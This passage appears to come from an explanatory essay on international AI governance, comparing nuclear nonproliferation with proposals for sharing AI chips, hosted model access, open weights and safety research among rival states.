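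Neither India nor Pakistan had joined the NPT, so these cases mainly show the danger of sharing technology without full inspections. North Korea did join, in 1985, after the Soviet Union had trained its scientists and supplied a research reactor. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

The NPT's rewards have not always gone only to its members. In 2008 supplier countries exempted India from their usual requirement of full inspections, which let it take part in civilian nuclear trade without joining the treaty. An AI agreement would have the same problem if its members made exceptions for valuable partners.

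Shared technology was probably not the main reason the NPT succeeded. Finke argues that members accepted unusually intrusive inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI could make an agreement more attractive to governments that already fear an unrestricted race, but it may not persuade those that don't.

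### Copying the exchange for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes two institutions based on those that govern nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would promote access to AI and check that states followed safety rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose regulations the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

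Belfield points out that chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of dual-use nuclear equipment that suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies.

In other ways, chips are riskier to share than reactors. A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so its supplier can stop deliveries if the buyer cheats, whereas a chip can run for years without its maker's help. Ordinary reactor fuel also needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, but a chip used to run AI models for customers can train a forbidden model without modification.

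Imported chips would also become more dangerous as training methods improved, so a state could follow every rule when it imported its chips and still have the means for a breakout a few years later. Belfield assumes that frontier AI will keep needing more compute, and accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

Sharing access to models avoids most of these problems. Belfield describes two ways for the United States and its allies to share a model they had trained together. Users everywhere could connect to a central service, or a licensed organization in each country could hold a copy of the weights and run its own service. Local copies would be faster to use and harder for one government to switch off, but each copy would make a leak more likely.

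### Access that a foreign government can cut off

A recent US export order gave governments a reason to distrust offers of hosted access, because it led Anthropic to disable its two strongest models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Commerce Department issued the order on June 12 and made exceptions for some trusted partners two weeks later. International users got the more widely used model back on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

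The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it was apparently the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to a running AI model. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although many European countries were American allies.

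Few countries can afford to do the same with frontier AI, so open weights are the obvious alternative. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a country could run open-weight models for its government and essential services on its own computers for tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a foreign state can also close a hosting service. Storing weights protects a country's access only to the models it already has.

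A country may prefer a less valuable open-weight model if it risks losing access to a closed one. Suppose the closed model is worth 10 a year to the country and the open-weight model is worth 7. If the provider withdraws the closed model, the country loses the 10 and spends another 10 replacing it in a hurry. If the chance of withdrawal each year is q, the closed model is worth 10(1 − q) − 10q on average, or 10 − 20q, so the open-weight model is better when q is above 15 percent. If the provider gives enough notice to reduce the replacement cost to 2, the cutoff rises to 25 percent.

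Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and compensation. An agreement on pacing would need more specific terms that let the provider end access if a state cheats, but not over an unrelated trade dispute. If cheating did not put access at risk, the offer would give states no reason to comply. One solution is to allow withdrawal only after an independent body has found a violation. Washington might refuse, because it would lose some of its power to use AI access as a bargaining tool.

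Dependent states would have good reason to insist on such a guarantee if the agreement also banned the release of strong open-weight models, because the ban would remove their fallback.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals could also share ways of making AI safer. American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four dangers in such cooperation.

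Joint safety research could make AI more capable in general. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them better behaved and more useful. Cooperation could also help a rival catch up or expose secrets. For example, testers need sensitive knowledge about biological weapons to check whether a model can help make them. A partner could also hide a backdoor in software the two sides build together.

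Safer AI can also make racing more attractive. In the two-state example with an advantage of 7, both states slow down, but both would race if every risk were half as high. If shared safety research halved the risks, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 2 percent in the joint slowdown to 10 percent in the race. This is a reason to share safety research as part of an agreement rather than instead of one.

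Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification and shared protocols (agreed procedures) particularly suitable for cooperation. Both governments need to trust verification tools, and a tool that only one side understands is of little use to the other. The governments can still keep some details secret, such as which samples an inspector will check.

In the early 1960s, the United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival by giving the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that sharing more complex safety technology requires closer cooperation and much more trust. Many AI safety methods may fall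 into this category because they depend on the details of how a company trains its models.

### Is open release the fairest way to share?

Supporters of open release can argue that it treats everyone equally. A hospital in Kenya gets the same weights as a bank in New York. It doesn't have to ask permission, it can adapt the model to local languages, and no foreign government can take the model away. India has made open models a core part of its national AI program, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama models, as Dennis and colleagues report.

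In practice, users benefit unequally. The 64 chips needed to run Kimi K3 would cost about $2 million at H100 prices, excluding servers and electricity. A large company can buy them easily, but many rural clinics have no reliable power.

The strongest objection to open release is that it spreads the danger as well as the benefits, and nobody can reverse it. If criminals used a released model to attack hospitals or make a virus, the victims might live in countries that had no say in the release. Dennis and colleagues warn that poorer countries could suffer more because they have fewer resources to prevent and respond to such harm. A rule that gives everyone the same access can therefore have unfair results.

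Open release is probably the fairest option for models that add little to what attackers can already do. It also spares poorer countries from relying on a promise that a foreign government might break. For a model that would make mass harm much easier, hosted access with strong guarantees is fairer to the people who would bear the risk, even though it leaves the provider with more power. Of the two options, only hosted access can be offered in return for restraint, because a state that refuses to slow down can download open weights too.
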